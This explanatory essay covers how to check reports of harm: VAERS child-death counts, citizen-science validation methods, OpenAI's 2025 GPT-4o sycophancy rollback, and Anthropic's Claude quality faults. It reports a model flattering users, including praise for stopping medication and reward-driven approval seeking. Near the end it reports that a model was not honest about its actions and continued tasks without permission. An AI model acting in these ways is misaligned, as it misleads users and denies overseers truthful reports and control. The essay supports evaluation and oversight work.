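On 28 November 2025, Prasad, the FDA's head of vaccines, told his staff that COVID-19 vaccination had killed "at least 10 children". In his memo, *Deaths in children due to COVID-19 vaccines and CBER's path forward*, Prasad (2025) wrote that career staff reached this figure by analysing 96 deaths reported to VAERS, and that the real number was higher. According to FactCheck.org, he used the deaths to justify stricter rules for approving vaccines. Twelve former FDA commissioners objected that agency staff had already reviewed the reported deaths and drawn different conclusions.

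The staff review of the 96 deaths, dated a week after the memo, gave lower numbers. Medical officers discussed each case and placed it in a category devised by the World Health Organization and its drug-monitoring centre in Uppsala:

| Category | Meaning | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | No other explanation; requires, among other things, a plausible response to withdrawing the drug | 0 |
| Probable | Another cause is unlikely | 2 |
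| Possible | Disease or another drug could also explain the death | 5 |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, or another cause is plausible | 62 |
| Unassessable | Too little information, or contradictory information | 27 |

Prasad counted "possible" cases as deaths caused by the vaccine, which the definition of "possible" does not support. Even with those cases included, the staff total is seven, not ten. Suicide was one of the more common causes of death among the 96.

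Some of Prasad's critics overcorrected. BioSpace's *FDA's own report shows no child deaths definitively caused by COVID vaccination* (2026) emphasised that there were no "certain" cases, but this is almost no evidence that the vaccine was harmless. Doctors cannot withdraw a vaccine after injecting it, and a dead patient cannot recover, so a death could hardly qualify as certain even if the vaccine had caused it.

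All seven children who died had autopsies, and five had myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle that was already a known side effect of these vaccines. The staff concluded that fatal myocarditis was new safety information, because the product labels did not mention deaths. They also warned that experts can disagree about such classifications and that the categories do not measure how likely a link to the vaccine is.

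Finding the rate requires other data, as the staff acknowledged. Inside Medicine's *FDA vaccine chief's memo cited 10 pediatric Covid-19 vaccine deaths* divided the seven deaths by 138 million doses to get a rate of one death per 19.7 million doses. But those doses were distributed for children under 12, and six of the seven who died were 13 or older. Studies that start with a known population provide better evidence. FactCheck.org cites a Korean study that found 21 deaths from vaccine-related myocarditis among 44 million vaccinated people of all ages, or about one in 2 million. CIDRAP's *Manufacturing a scandal*, an opinion article, cites a French study of 558 people hospitalized with myocarditis after vaccination, none of whom died in the hospital.

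Johnson made a much larger claim from the raw count. In May 2026 he wrote that VAERS contained 39,077 reports of deaths worldwide after COVID-19 vaccination, 9,329 of them within two days, and that this should have been enough to raise the alarm. He also cited a 2010 study which found that people reported fewer than 1% of adverse events to VAERS. Heim (2026) reports that in a broadcast two days earlier, Johnson had suggested the true number of deaths could be 100 times higher, or about 3.9 million.

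Multiplying reported deaths to correct for under-reporting fails because people report deaths much more readily than sore arms, and providers had a legal duty to report deaths. It also treats every reported death as caused by the vaccine. Under-reporting means that some deaths caused by the vaccine are missing from the reports, but the deaths that were reported may still be coincidental.

The deaths within two days are not surprising either. Americans received more than 600 million doses, and about 1% of the population dies each year. If people had received their doses on random days, about 33,000 deaths would have followed within two days by coincidence. People close to death are less likely to get vaccinated, but even a third of that number would exceed the 9,329 reports from the whole world. The count is therefore no evidence that the vaccines caused deaths, though it doesn't rule that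 out. The large share of reported deaths that came soon after vaccination isn't evidence either, since people are more likely to suspect a vaccine and report a death when it follows quickly.

Johnson's complaint about masking is better supported. COVID-19 vaccines accounted for so many VAERS reports in 2021 that analysts using the whole database were largely comparing these vaccines with one another. According to Johnson, FDA officials saw an analysis in March 2021 that used a newer method to find about 25 previously hidden signals, including sudden cardiac death and facial paralysis, but they kept the old method. The signals deserved investigation but did not establish harm. Heim cites a 2026 National Institutes of Health analysis that found no evidence that the vaccines increased sudden cardiac death in healthy young adults.

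In November 2026 Johnson released another FDA memo, on 88 reported deaths of young adults. *Chairman Johnson Releases Internal FDA Memo on COVID-19 Vaccine Deaths* (Raflik, 2026) reports that the memo classified three of the deaths as "possibly" related to the vaccines. The three who died were women aged 19 to 21 who developed myocarditis after a second dose.

The number of reports may soon rise for reasons unrelated to vaccine safety. In October 2026 the US health department announced a proposal to pay doctors for reporting suspected injuries to VAERS, and a requirement for electronic health records to capture adverse events after vaccination (Aboulenein (2026), in *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*). Payment would probably increase both accurate and mistaken reports. The electronic records could be more useful if researchers can also use them to count the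 vaccinated people who had no adverse event.

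## How citizen-science projects check volunteers' observations

In citizen science, volunteers collect or sort data for researchers. The organisers have the same doubts about untrained observers as the regulators who run VAERS, but they can often ask other people to look at the same thing. They have also measured how well these repeat observations work as a check.

Four large projects illustrate the main checks. Galaxy Zoo volunteers sort telescope images of galaxies by shape. Snapshot Serengeti volunteers name the animals in photographs from automatic cameras in a Tanzanian national park. iNaturalist users upload photographs or recordings of wild organisms for other users to identify. eBird collects birdwatchers' sightings.

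*Assessing data quality in citizen science* (Kosmala et al., 2016) distinguishes capturing data from classifying it. Telescopes and cameras capture the images for Galaxy Zoo and Snapshot Serengeti, so anyone can check a volunteer's classification against the image. eBird users do both at once, and the bird has usually gone by the time anyone questions the record. A report of an AI failure is similarly hard to check unless the reporter saved a transcript.

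### Asking many people about the same item

Snapshot Serengeti shows each set of photographs to one volunteer after another and accepts the most common answer. It stops showing a set if the first five volunteers all answer "nothing here", if ten in total say so, or if ten name the same species. Otherwise it stops after 25 volunteers have named a species.

The volunteers had no training and took no entry test, and individually they were right about 85% of the time. In *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data*, Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues (2016) compared the volunteers' combined answers with those of an expert panel on 3,829 images and found 97.9% agreement. Individual experts scored 96.6% against the same panel. Experts can make mistakes because clicking through thousands of photographs is tiring, and a tired researcher misses animals or presses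 the wrong button.

If volunteers who are each right 85% of the time made independent mistakes, a majority of five would be right about 97% of the time. Swanson and colleagues found only 90% accuracy with five volunteers and 95% with ten, probably because many people make the same mistake on some photographs. For very rare animals such as striped hyenas, accuracy stayed low even after 30 volunteers had answered.

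Disagreement among volunteers is a useful warning. Swanson and colleagues measured it with an index called evenness:

evenness = −(sum of p × ln p) / ln S

Here S is the number of species that volunteers named and p is each species' share of the answers. If 14 people say wildebeest and one says buffalo, evenness is 0.35. If seven say wildebeest, five buffalo and three topi (another antelope), evenness is 0.95. The combined answer was right 99.8% of the time when evenness was below 0.5, and 85% of the time when evenness was above 0.5. Researchers can therefore send the disputed images to experts and accept the volunteers' answers for the rest.

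iNaturalist needs fewer people. A record with the necessary details becomes "Research Grade" once it has at least two identifications and more than two-thirds of them agree. But the second person can see what the first one wrote, so two matching identifications are weaker evidence than two separate ones.

### Test items with known answers

*Galaxy Zoo* (Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues, 2008) describes an entry test in which newcomers had to classify more than 11 of 15 sample galaxies correctly. The project team had removed galaxies from the test when its own members disagreed on them, so passing showed that a volunteer understood the categories but not that they could judge a difficult image.

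Other projects mix test items into the ordinary work. Stardust@home, a search for interstellar dust, uses images that professionals have already classified, and Planet Hunters, a search for planets around other stars, uses artificial signals. If a volunteer marks 40 of the 50 test items that contain the target and 5 of the 50 that don't, the volunteer's detection rate is 80% and the false alarm rate is 10%.

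Galaxy Zoo also used altered images to look for mistakes that volunteers had in common. Volunteers had classified slightly more spiral galaxies as anticlockwise than as clockwise. If the sky really contained more anticlockwise spirals, mirror images of the same galaxies would show more clockwise ones. Instead, the volunteers showed a significant bias towards answering "anticlockwise". Comparing their answers with one another could not have exposed this bias, because they shared it. The volunteers also classified more carefully during the bias study than before it, so tests of people can be affected by something like evaluation awareness too.

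### Flagging unlikely records for experts

eBird cannot show a bird to a second volunteer, so it checks whether a record is plausible. Aceves-Bueno, Adeleye and colleagues (2017), in *The Accuracy of Citizen Science Data*, explain that eBird sets a maximum count for each species in each region and month, and follows up with anyone who reports more. Project FeederWatch, which collects counts of birds at garden feeders, similarly flags unlikely species and unusually large numbers. Regional experts then ask the observer for photographs and details. According to Kosmala and colleagues, only 1.3% of FeederWatch records needed this review over three years.

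Such filters miss plausible mistakes. If a birdwatcher mistakes a rare bird for a common one, the filter doesn't flag the report, and the project loses the rare record. In the Serengeti photographs, too, volunteers mostly confused animals of similar size, shape and colour. Their combined answers were right for every giraffe that experts checked, but only 70% of the time when they settled on "jackal" and 50% when they settled on "aardwolf". Swanson and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone studying a rare species also have experts review the disputed images of its common lookalikes.

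Expert review can also make vague records more precise. Botany One's *The wisdom of green thumbed crowds brings expertise to Western Australia* reports that experts reviewing iNaturalist's plant records in Western Australia refined more than 2,400 broad identifications to species level.

### Giving reliable volunteers more weight

Galaxy Zoo first gave every volunteer a weight of 1 and calculated the share of each galaxy's votes that went to each shape. It then reset each volunteer's weight to the average share their answers had received. Someone whose answers on three galaxies matched 90%, 80% and 40% of the votes would get 0.7, before rescaling to keep the average weight at 1. The team recounted the votes with the new weights and repeated the process until the weights settled.

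Lintott and colleagues gave more weight to volunteers who tended to agree with the majority, but they warn that the majority can be wrong. The weights changed very few classifications but moved about 35,000 more elliptical galaxies above the team's threshold of 80% agreement. The higher agreement doesn't show that the classifications became more accurate, because the weights reduced the influence of people who disagreed.

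Later versions were more cautious. *Galaxy Zoo* (2016), a catalogue of images from the Hubble Space Telescope, gave full weight to the most consistent 95% of volunteers, and weighting had minimal overall effect. *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* (2021) instead looked for implausible behaviour. Some volunteers labelled most images as artefacts (faults in the image), apparently because that answer skipped the remaining questions and brought up the next galaxy. One part of the project dropped 643 such volunteers, who were 1.1% of the total but had made 11% of the classifications.

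Weighting volunteers had a larger effect in Snapshot Serengeti. Kosmala and colleagues report that giving more weight to volunteers who agreed with others more often raised accuracy from 96.4% to 98.6%, which removed more than half of the errors. They also describe how researchers estimated eBird users' skill from how quickly their species lists grew. Adding these estimates to models of where birds live improved the models for about 90% of 120 species.

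iNaturalist gives experts no extra weight. A staff member suggested in the *Identification quality experiment update* that an identifier's "earned reputation" could help predict whether a record was right, but a well-known expert's identification still counts the same as a beginner's.

### Estimating error rates without known answers

A single weight hides the difference between two kinds of error. One volunteer may miss half the animals but never report one that isn't there, while another sees lions in empty grass. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates even when nobody knows the true answers. They designed the method for patient records, but it works for any question that several people have answered about the same items. For yes-or-no questions, the steps are:

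1. Guess the true answer for each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate each observer's detection rate and false alarm rate, as well as the share of items for which the answer is yes.
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that the true answer to each item is yes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the numbers stop changing.

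Dawid and Skene call this procedure "slow but sure".

Suppose two volunteers review a chatbot transcript for a dangerous error, and 10% of such transcripts contain one. Volunteer A detects 80% of errors and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound transcripts. Volunteer B detects 60% and raises a false alarm on 30%. A says yes, which has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.1 = 8. B says no, which has a ratio of 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Step 3 then gives

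posterior odds = 1/9 × 8 × 0.57 ≈ 0.51

or a probability of about 34%. If A had said no and B had said yes, the probability would be only about 5%. A majority vote would treat both cases as ties.

In the next round of step 2, the transcript counts as 34% of a faulty one and 66% of a sound one, so A's answer adds 0.34 to A's correct detections and 0.66 to A's false alarms. The method also gives no weight to a volunteer who says yes to everything, because that person's detection rate and false alarm rate are both 100%, and each yes therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.

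The method needs at least three observers unless the analyst has other information. Yes-or-no answers from two observers give three independent figures (how often both say yes, how often only A does, and how often only B does). But the analyst has to estimate five unknowns, which are two error rates for each observer and the share of true cases. Three observers give seven figures for seven unknowns. Even then, the analyst has to assume that most observers do better than chance, because the answers would fit equally well if every yes meant no.

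Dawid and Skene's basic model also treats observers' mistakes as independent. If a transcript contains an error that sounds like good medical advice, most reviewers may approve it. The model will then rate the transcript as sound and lower the estimated accuracy of the one reviewer who caught the error. Adding some transcripts with known answers helps reveal this problem.

### How accurate volunteers are

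Accuracy depends heavily on the task, as comparisons with experts show.

| Project | Task | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo | Direction of a galaxy's spiral arms | 99.6% |
| Snapshot Serengeti | Species in a photograph | 97.9% |
| iNaturalist, May 2024 | Species or group in a Research Grade record | 95% |
| Radio Galaxy Zoo | Matching radio emission to its galaxy | 74% |

Each project chose its own items and experts, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the volunteers. The Galaxy Zoo figure covers only clear cases, in which at least 80% of the weighted votes agreed. The Serengeti figure leaves out photographs in which volunteers typically reported more than one species. *Radio Galaxy Zoo* (2015) used only 100 test images, and most of the disagreements were over complicated images or ones on which the experts agreed with one another more than the volunteers did.

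Experts also make mistakes. Galaxy Zoo's classifications differed from an astronomer's catalogue on the direction of ten spirals, and the catalogue was wrong in all ten cases. Kosmala and colleagues cite a study in which experienced observers flying over Alaska in ideal conditions recorded only 68% of the moose known to be there. They say volunteers typically identify species with 70% to 95% accuracy, and argue that researchers should judge each dataset by how the project collected and checked it.

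Kosmala and colleagues also found that volunteers do better on easy tasks and often improve with experience. New Serengeti volunteers averaged 78.5% accuracy, while most of those who had classified hundreds of images exceeded 90%. Some of that difference may arise because less accurate volunteers leave. *Galaxy Zoo 2* (2013) found a similar pattern but could not determine whether volunteers were improving or the inconsistent ones were leaving.

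Aceves-Bueno and colleagues were less optimistic. They collected 63 studies in ecology and environmental science that compared volunteers' data with professionals' data or another reference, and extracted 1,363 comparisons. The share that met their minimum standard depended on the statistic:

| Standard | Share that met it |
|---|---|
| No statistically significant difference | 62% |
| At least 80% agreement | 55% |
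| Correlation of at least 0.5 | 51% |

Yet 73% of the studies' abstracts described the volunteers' data favourably. Anyone who read only the abstracts would probably overestimate the quality of the data.

Even these standards are easy to meet. A small study can find no significant difference between good data and bad data, just as an experiment with 40 hives can fail to detect an insecticide's harm. Agreement can also arise by chance. If two people each record a plant as absent from 90% of sites, choosing the sites at random, they will agree about 82% of the time and pass the 80% test. Aceves-Bueno and colleagues recommend adding a statistic that corrects for chance, and deciding how accurate the data must be before collecting them.

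They also looked for features of projects that predicted agreement. Training was associated with agreement about 22 percentage points higher, specialised knowledge with about 10 points, and participation for seven months to a year with about 19 points, though the last result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. An economic or health stake in the results had the largest association, at 68 points. Farmers, beekeepers and companies that deploy AI systems all have such a stake. But the direction of these effects is more believable than their size, because the model explained only about 20% of the variation and predicts agreement well above 100% for some combinations of features.

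iNaturalist has since begun auditing random samples of its own records. In February 2024, iNaturalist (2024) estimated that 97% of Research Grade records were correct, compared with 79% of those still awaiting enough identifications. loarie (2024), in *A larger experiment to learn about the accuracy of iNaturalist observations*, reported only 81% for common European fungi. By May the audits had covered 22,000 records, but iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024) says that the samples of rarely recorded groups were still too small for confident estimates. A more recent audit, cited by Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues, in *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data*, found that 1% of Research Grade records were wrong and another 8% were uncertain.

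These audits are not fully independent of the community they assess. In the May audit, iNaturalist chose validators who had made at least three identifications in the relevant group that other users later agreed with. The validators could also see one another's answers, and one complained that every record already had two to four new identifications. The audit could therefore miss a mistake that is common among experienced users.

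### Which checks work for incident reports

Someone who reports an AI failure is usually the only witness, and often nobody knows the correct answer. The pharmacist from the earlier example sees one conversation, and the staff won't report an overdose they don't notice.

Repeated classification still works if the reporter saves the evidence. Swanson and colleagues suggest that volunteers in the field take photographs so that several people can identify the animal later. A transcript serves the same purpose. The developer can send it to five pharmacists who cannot see one another's answers, then pass split decisions to a specialist. This shows whether the advice in the transcript was dangerous, though the developer still has to check that the transcript is genuine.

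Test items and the Dawid-Skene method also work for those five reviewers. The developer can include transcripts with known errors to measure each reviewer's detection rate. Testing a working pharmacy this way would mean sending wrong doses to real customers. The Dawid-Skene method doesn't work on the original reports either, because it needs people to answer no as well as yes. A pharmacy that reports nothing may have had no failures, missed them or been too busy to report them.

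Weights based on track record are much less useful for people who report incidents than for volunteers who classify images. *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* judged volunteers only after at least 150 classifications, but most people will report few AI failures. If a pharmacy has sent ten reports and the developer has confirmed eight, the 95% confidence interval for its long-run confirmation rate runs from about 44% to 97%. Even a precise confirmation rate would not measure how many failures the pharmacy missed.

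Having many witnesses helps when a failure affects many users at once. The US Geological Survey's "Did You Feel It?" programme has collected more than 750,000 public reports of earthquakes, and Kosmala and colleagues write that these yield highly accurate measures of an earthquake's strength when compared with ground sensors. Like an earthquake, a faulty update that changes a chatbot's answers for everyone has many witnesses, but a dosing error in one conversation does not.

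These checks cannot reveal a failure that nobody noticed. The Serengeti cameras photograph animals whether or not anyone is watching. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is a random sample of its ordinary conversations.

Automatic flags need the most care. Callaghan and colleagues advise extra scrutiny for records of threatened species or of species outside their known range. This is sensible because such records are more likely to be wrong and matter more. But rejecting a correct record does more harm in some projects than in others. eBird receives millions of observations a month, so its range maps will barely change if a reviewer rejects one genuine sighting of a stray bird, whereas a safety evaluator who rejects the first genuine report of a new kind of failure may lose the most valuable report of the year.

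Suppose a developer receives 10,000 reports and flags 1.3% of them as unlikely, the same share as FeederWatch. If 5 of the 130 flagged reports describe real and previously unknown failures, and each report takes half an hour to review, discarding the flagged reports saves 65 hours of work but loses those five discoveries. The developer should review the flagged reports first, and should not close one just because it lacks a transcript, since people rarely prepare to document a failure they don't expect.

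Reports that look ordinary also need some checking. A deployer may file a tenfold overdose under "wrong answer", much as a volunteer can record a rare animal as a common one. An evaluator looking for dosing errors should therefore read a sample of the "wrong answer" reports as well as those that mention doses.

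## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily, a fault called sycophancy. The update had passed OpenAI's tests, and the users who tried it before the release had liked it. Three days after the release began, when examples of its behaviour had spread widely on social media, the company decided to withdraw it.

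### The release and the rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the sequence of events. The company began the release on Thursday 24 April, finished it the next day and then monitored usage and feedback. By Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

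The users' examples ranged from silly to dangerous. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* describes a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to say it was "proud" of someone for coming off their medication. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, cite posts in which ChatGPT endorsed conspiracy theories and a flat earth. They also found that some users had set out to provoke bad answers, as red-team testers do. Those posts are evidence that ChatGPT gave such answers, but not of how often it did.

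### What OpenAI knew before the release

OpenAI had three kinds of evidence before the release, and its users supplied a fourth.

| Evidence | Result | Could it reveal sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (tests on prepared prompts) | Generally good | No launch test measured it |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users liked the model | Flattery could raise the score |
| Expert testers' impressions | Some felt the model was slightly off | Yes, but only as an impression |
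| Public posts after the release | Specific examples of bad answers | Yes, readers could see the answers |

The offline evaluations covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and general chat. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, even though the company's published rules for its models already discouraged it. A sycophantic model could do about as well on these tests as a sound one, so the good results had a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence about sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a suitable test in 2022, so testing for sycophancy was feasible.

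The trial was an A/B test, in which some users receive a new version and the company compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many candidate versions and tried out the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. OpenAI released a version known as HH, whose answers users preferred and which they were more likely to come back to daily.

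Accounts differ on how specific the expert testers' warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. An evaluator can design an experiment almost directly from a complaint that a model validates people too much, but has little to test if the complaint is only that the model feels off.

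OpenAI launched the update because the trial users liked the model, and later called this the wrong decision. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) judges that the biggest mistake was giving the automated tests and the trial more weight than the testers' warning. This is easier to see in hindsight. Testers who object to every update will be right about the bad ones, so their warning is hard to weigh without knowing how often they had objected to updates that turned out well. But OpenAI could have checked the warning by delaying the launch for a few days, asking the old and new versions to comment on a few hundred bad ideas, and comparing the answers.

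### Why flattery raised the ratings

ChatGPT users can rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI had added these ratings to the reward signals used in training, the scores that determine what kinds of answer a model learns to give. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

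The A/B test also used thumbs ratings, along with users' preferences between pairs of answers and how much they used ChatGPT. This made it a poor check on the new reward signal. If people give flattery a thumbs-up during training, they will probably do the same in an A/B test, and the model will look better whether or not its advice has improved.

An invented example shows how a dangerous change can raise an average rating. Suppose 5% of rated answers reply to someone proposing a harmful idea. The old model argues with these people, and 50% of them approve of its answer. The new model agrees with them, and 80% approve. For all other answers, the new model's warmer tone raises approval from 70% to 74%.

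old approval = 0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 50% = 69%

new approval = 0.95 × 74% + 0.05 × 80% = 74.3%

The harmful answers contribute to the rise in approval. Even if everyone who received one recognised the danger and clicked thumbs-down, approval would still rise, to 70.3%, because the warmer tone pleased many other people.

### Approval ratings and described failures

Public ratings gave OpenAI misleading feedback on the update, which public posts later corrected. A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer but not why, and the rater is also the person being flattered. A post that includes the request and the reply lets other people judge the answer, and they have less reason to be pleased by it. For example, someone who wants to stop taking a medicine may welcome encouragement that would alarm a pharmacist reading the screenshot.

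The posts did not show that most users disliked the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the critics as OpenAI's most vocal users, and most users may have kept enjoying the compliments. But the critics were claiming only that the harmful behaviour occurred, which some cases are enough to show. Congratulating people on dangerous decisions is a safety problem even if other users like the chatbot.

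The critics were only partly right about the cause. The rollback removed the version that had caused the outcry, but some of the sycophancy remained. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG. Altman, its chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that these included GG. The company did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. It also adjusted the system prompt of the model that remained in use, although OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that such prompts affect a model's answers less than further training does.

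Some of the earliest field reports looked like praise. In March, Altman and other executives received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The senders didn't think they were reporting a failure, so an evaluator who searched only for complaints would have missed their emails.

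Detailed complaints can also push a developer towards a worse product. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, some users said the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. Their accounts were presumably accurate, but their distress was also a sign of the attachment that OpenAI was starting to treat as a risk. By mid-October Altman was promising to make ChatGPT friendlier again. An evaluator can use a specific description to check what happened, but still needs a standard to decide whether it was a fault.

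### The promise to block launches

After the rollback, OpenAI committed to "blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. It said it would consider stopping a release over problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability or bad personality. Previously, it had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block launches. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and said it might let volunteers try some models early and comment on them. Those comments could give OpenAI descriptions of failures before a release, in addition to ratings.

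GPT-5 was the first major test of the new approach to sycophancy. OpenAI scored the models on prepared conversations that resembled real ones. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, where a lower score means less sycophancy. In an early trial with real users, OpenAI checked a random sample of answers and found 69% less sycophancy in those given to free users and 75% less in those given to paying users.

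The random sample is the stronger evidence, because it came from ordinary use and did not depend on complaints. But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and this repeats part of the problem with the thumbs ratings. A model can earn a better score by flattering people less or by flattering them in ways the scoring method misses. Human reviewers who had no part in designing the score could help tell which had happened.

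An overall rate of sycophancy can also hide much higher rates on particular topics. Anthropic found sycophancy in only 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, according to a 2026 passage that Willison quotes. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality.

### From accounts of delusion to measured rates

During the spring and summer of 2025, people described a more serious problem than flattery. ChatGPT had told a mother in Maine that she could talk to spirits in another dimension, and an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalised and three died. In August the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI.

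OpenAI had the conversations but had not looked for this problem in them. Its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company began to see the pattern after it considered users' reports together with the April episode and a study it had run with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In that study, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this does not show whether heavy use harmed people or people in difficulty used ChatGPT more.

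In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users showed signs of three problems in a given week. The last column assumes the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
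| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Dividing the 50 known crises by 800 million users gives a rate of one in 16 million, which might have seemed low enough to dismiss. The first row of the table shows possible signs of mania in about one in 1,400 users. Most of those users are not known to have had a crisis, so the two rates measure different things, but the gap between them shows that a count of published cases is a poor guide to how many people are at risk.

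The estimates are uncertain because the signs are rare. Suppose 0.02% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and an automatic detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. It will flag about 0.07% of users, and nearly three-quarters of those flags will be wrong. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false positives to find enough real cases, and warned that its estimates might change materially. The estimates also don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, since some users would have had the same symptoms without it.

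OpenAI also estimated that its latest update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory answers in real conversations by 65% for mental health and for suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. These are relative reductions, so readers cannot tell from them how many unsatisfactory answers remained. The company added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. OpenAI built the new test sets around cases that its existing models had handled poorly.

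### Two launch decisions in 2026

By August 2026, OpenAI was testing ChatGPT's default models in long conversations with simulated users, in which each message depends on the model's previous answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for that month's update, has no section on sycophancy but gives results for emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm. On the self-harm test, 9.9% of answers from the new GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules, compared with 3.3% for the previous default model. OpenAI did not see this increase in trials with real users. It released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

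The simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, so the result does not mean that bad answers tripled in ordinary use. But a trial with real users can miss a change in rare conversations. OpenAI had estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, which is about 500 in a million. If the share of bad answers to those messages doubled from 1% to 2%, a trial with a million messages for each model would include about 10 bad answers instead of 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This conflict between a worrying proxy measurement and a reassuring trial was the kind that the 2025 promise was meant to address.

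The same report describes a better use of complaints. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessor on conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors, and Sol's error rate was roughly 60% lower. The test measures whether a new model repeats mistakes that users noticed, not how often ChatGPT is wrong in general.

In September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was not always honest about what it had done and would continue with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI had said that deception could block a launch, so the cancellation is good evidence that the company takes that part of its promise seriously. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if, as in April 2025, the measurements looked good and only a few testers felt that something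 was wrong.

### Failures that do not spread

Dai and colleagues object that social media reveals only the kinds of failure that spread there. Sycophancy seemed to affect everyone, and anyone could show it with a funny or outrageous screenshot. Likes and reposts then showed OpenAI that many people had the same complaint. A post about a wrong dose given to one customer is much less interesting to share, and an uneven decline in quality, like those Anthropic missed in Claude, is hard to show in one screenshot.

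The difference is larger for rare failures. Suppose one in 1,000 people who encounter a failure posts about it. Among 500 million weekly users, a failure that affects half of them produces 250,000 posts, while one that affects 1 in 100,000 produces five. Those five people will probably never see one another's posts, and each may assume that the failure was a fluke.

Dai and colleagues compare the April complaints with accounts of "spiritual delusions" that people were posting on Reddit at about the same time. These were long personal stories, and many of the cases had begun weeks before the update. Writing in June 2025, they saw no reason to expect OpenAI to address the accounts publicly. OpenAI eventually did, but the delay supports their argument. The company began withdrawing the flattering update four days after its release began, whereas about seven months passed between the emails to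 Altman and the published rates, with newspaper investigations and a lawsuit in between. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that publicity was not the only difference, because a rollback could not solve the delusion problem.

They propose formal systems for collecting users' reports and analysing them together. Such systems could gather the five scattered posts, but they would not reach people like those who wrote to Altman in March, who thought ChatGPT was working wonderfully.

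## Complaints about Claude's quality in 2025 and 2026

Users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of falling quality in August 2025 and again in March 2026. Each time, Anthropic's evaluations at first showed nothing wrong, but the company eventually traced the decline to three separate changes. Many people could say only that Claude had got worse, while others noticed no difference.

### Three faults on Anthropic's servers in 2025

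Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of chip and aims for the same quality on all of them. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three overlapping faults undermined that aim.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
| Some servers had the wrong settings | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | By 2 September |
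| A compiler bug disrupted the choice of words | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 4 to 12 September |

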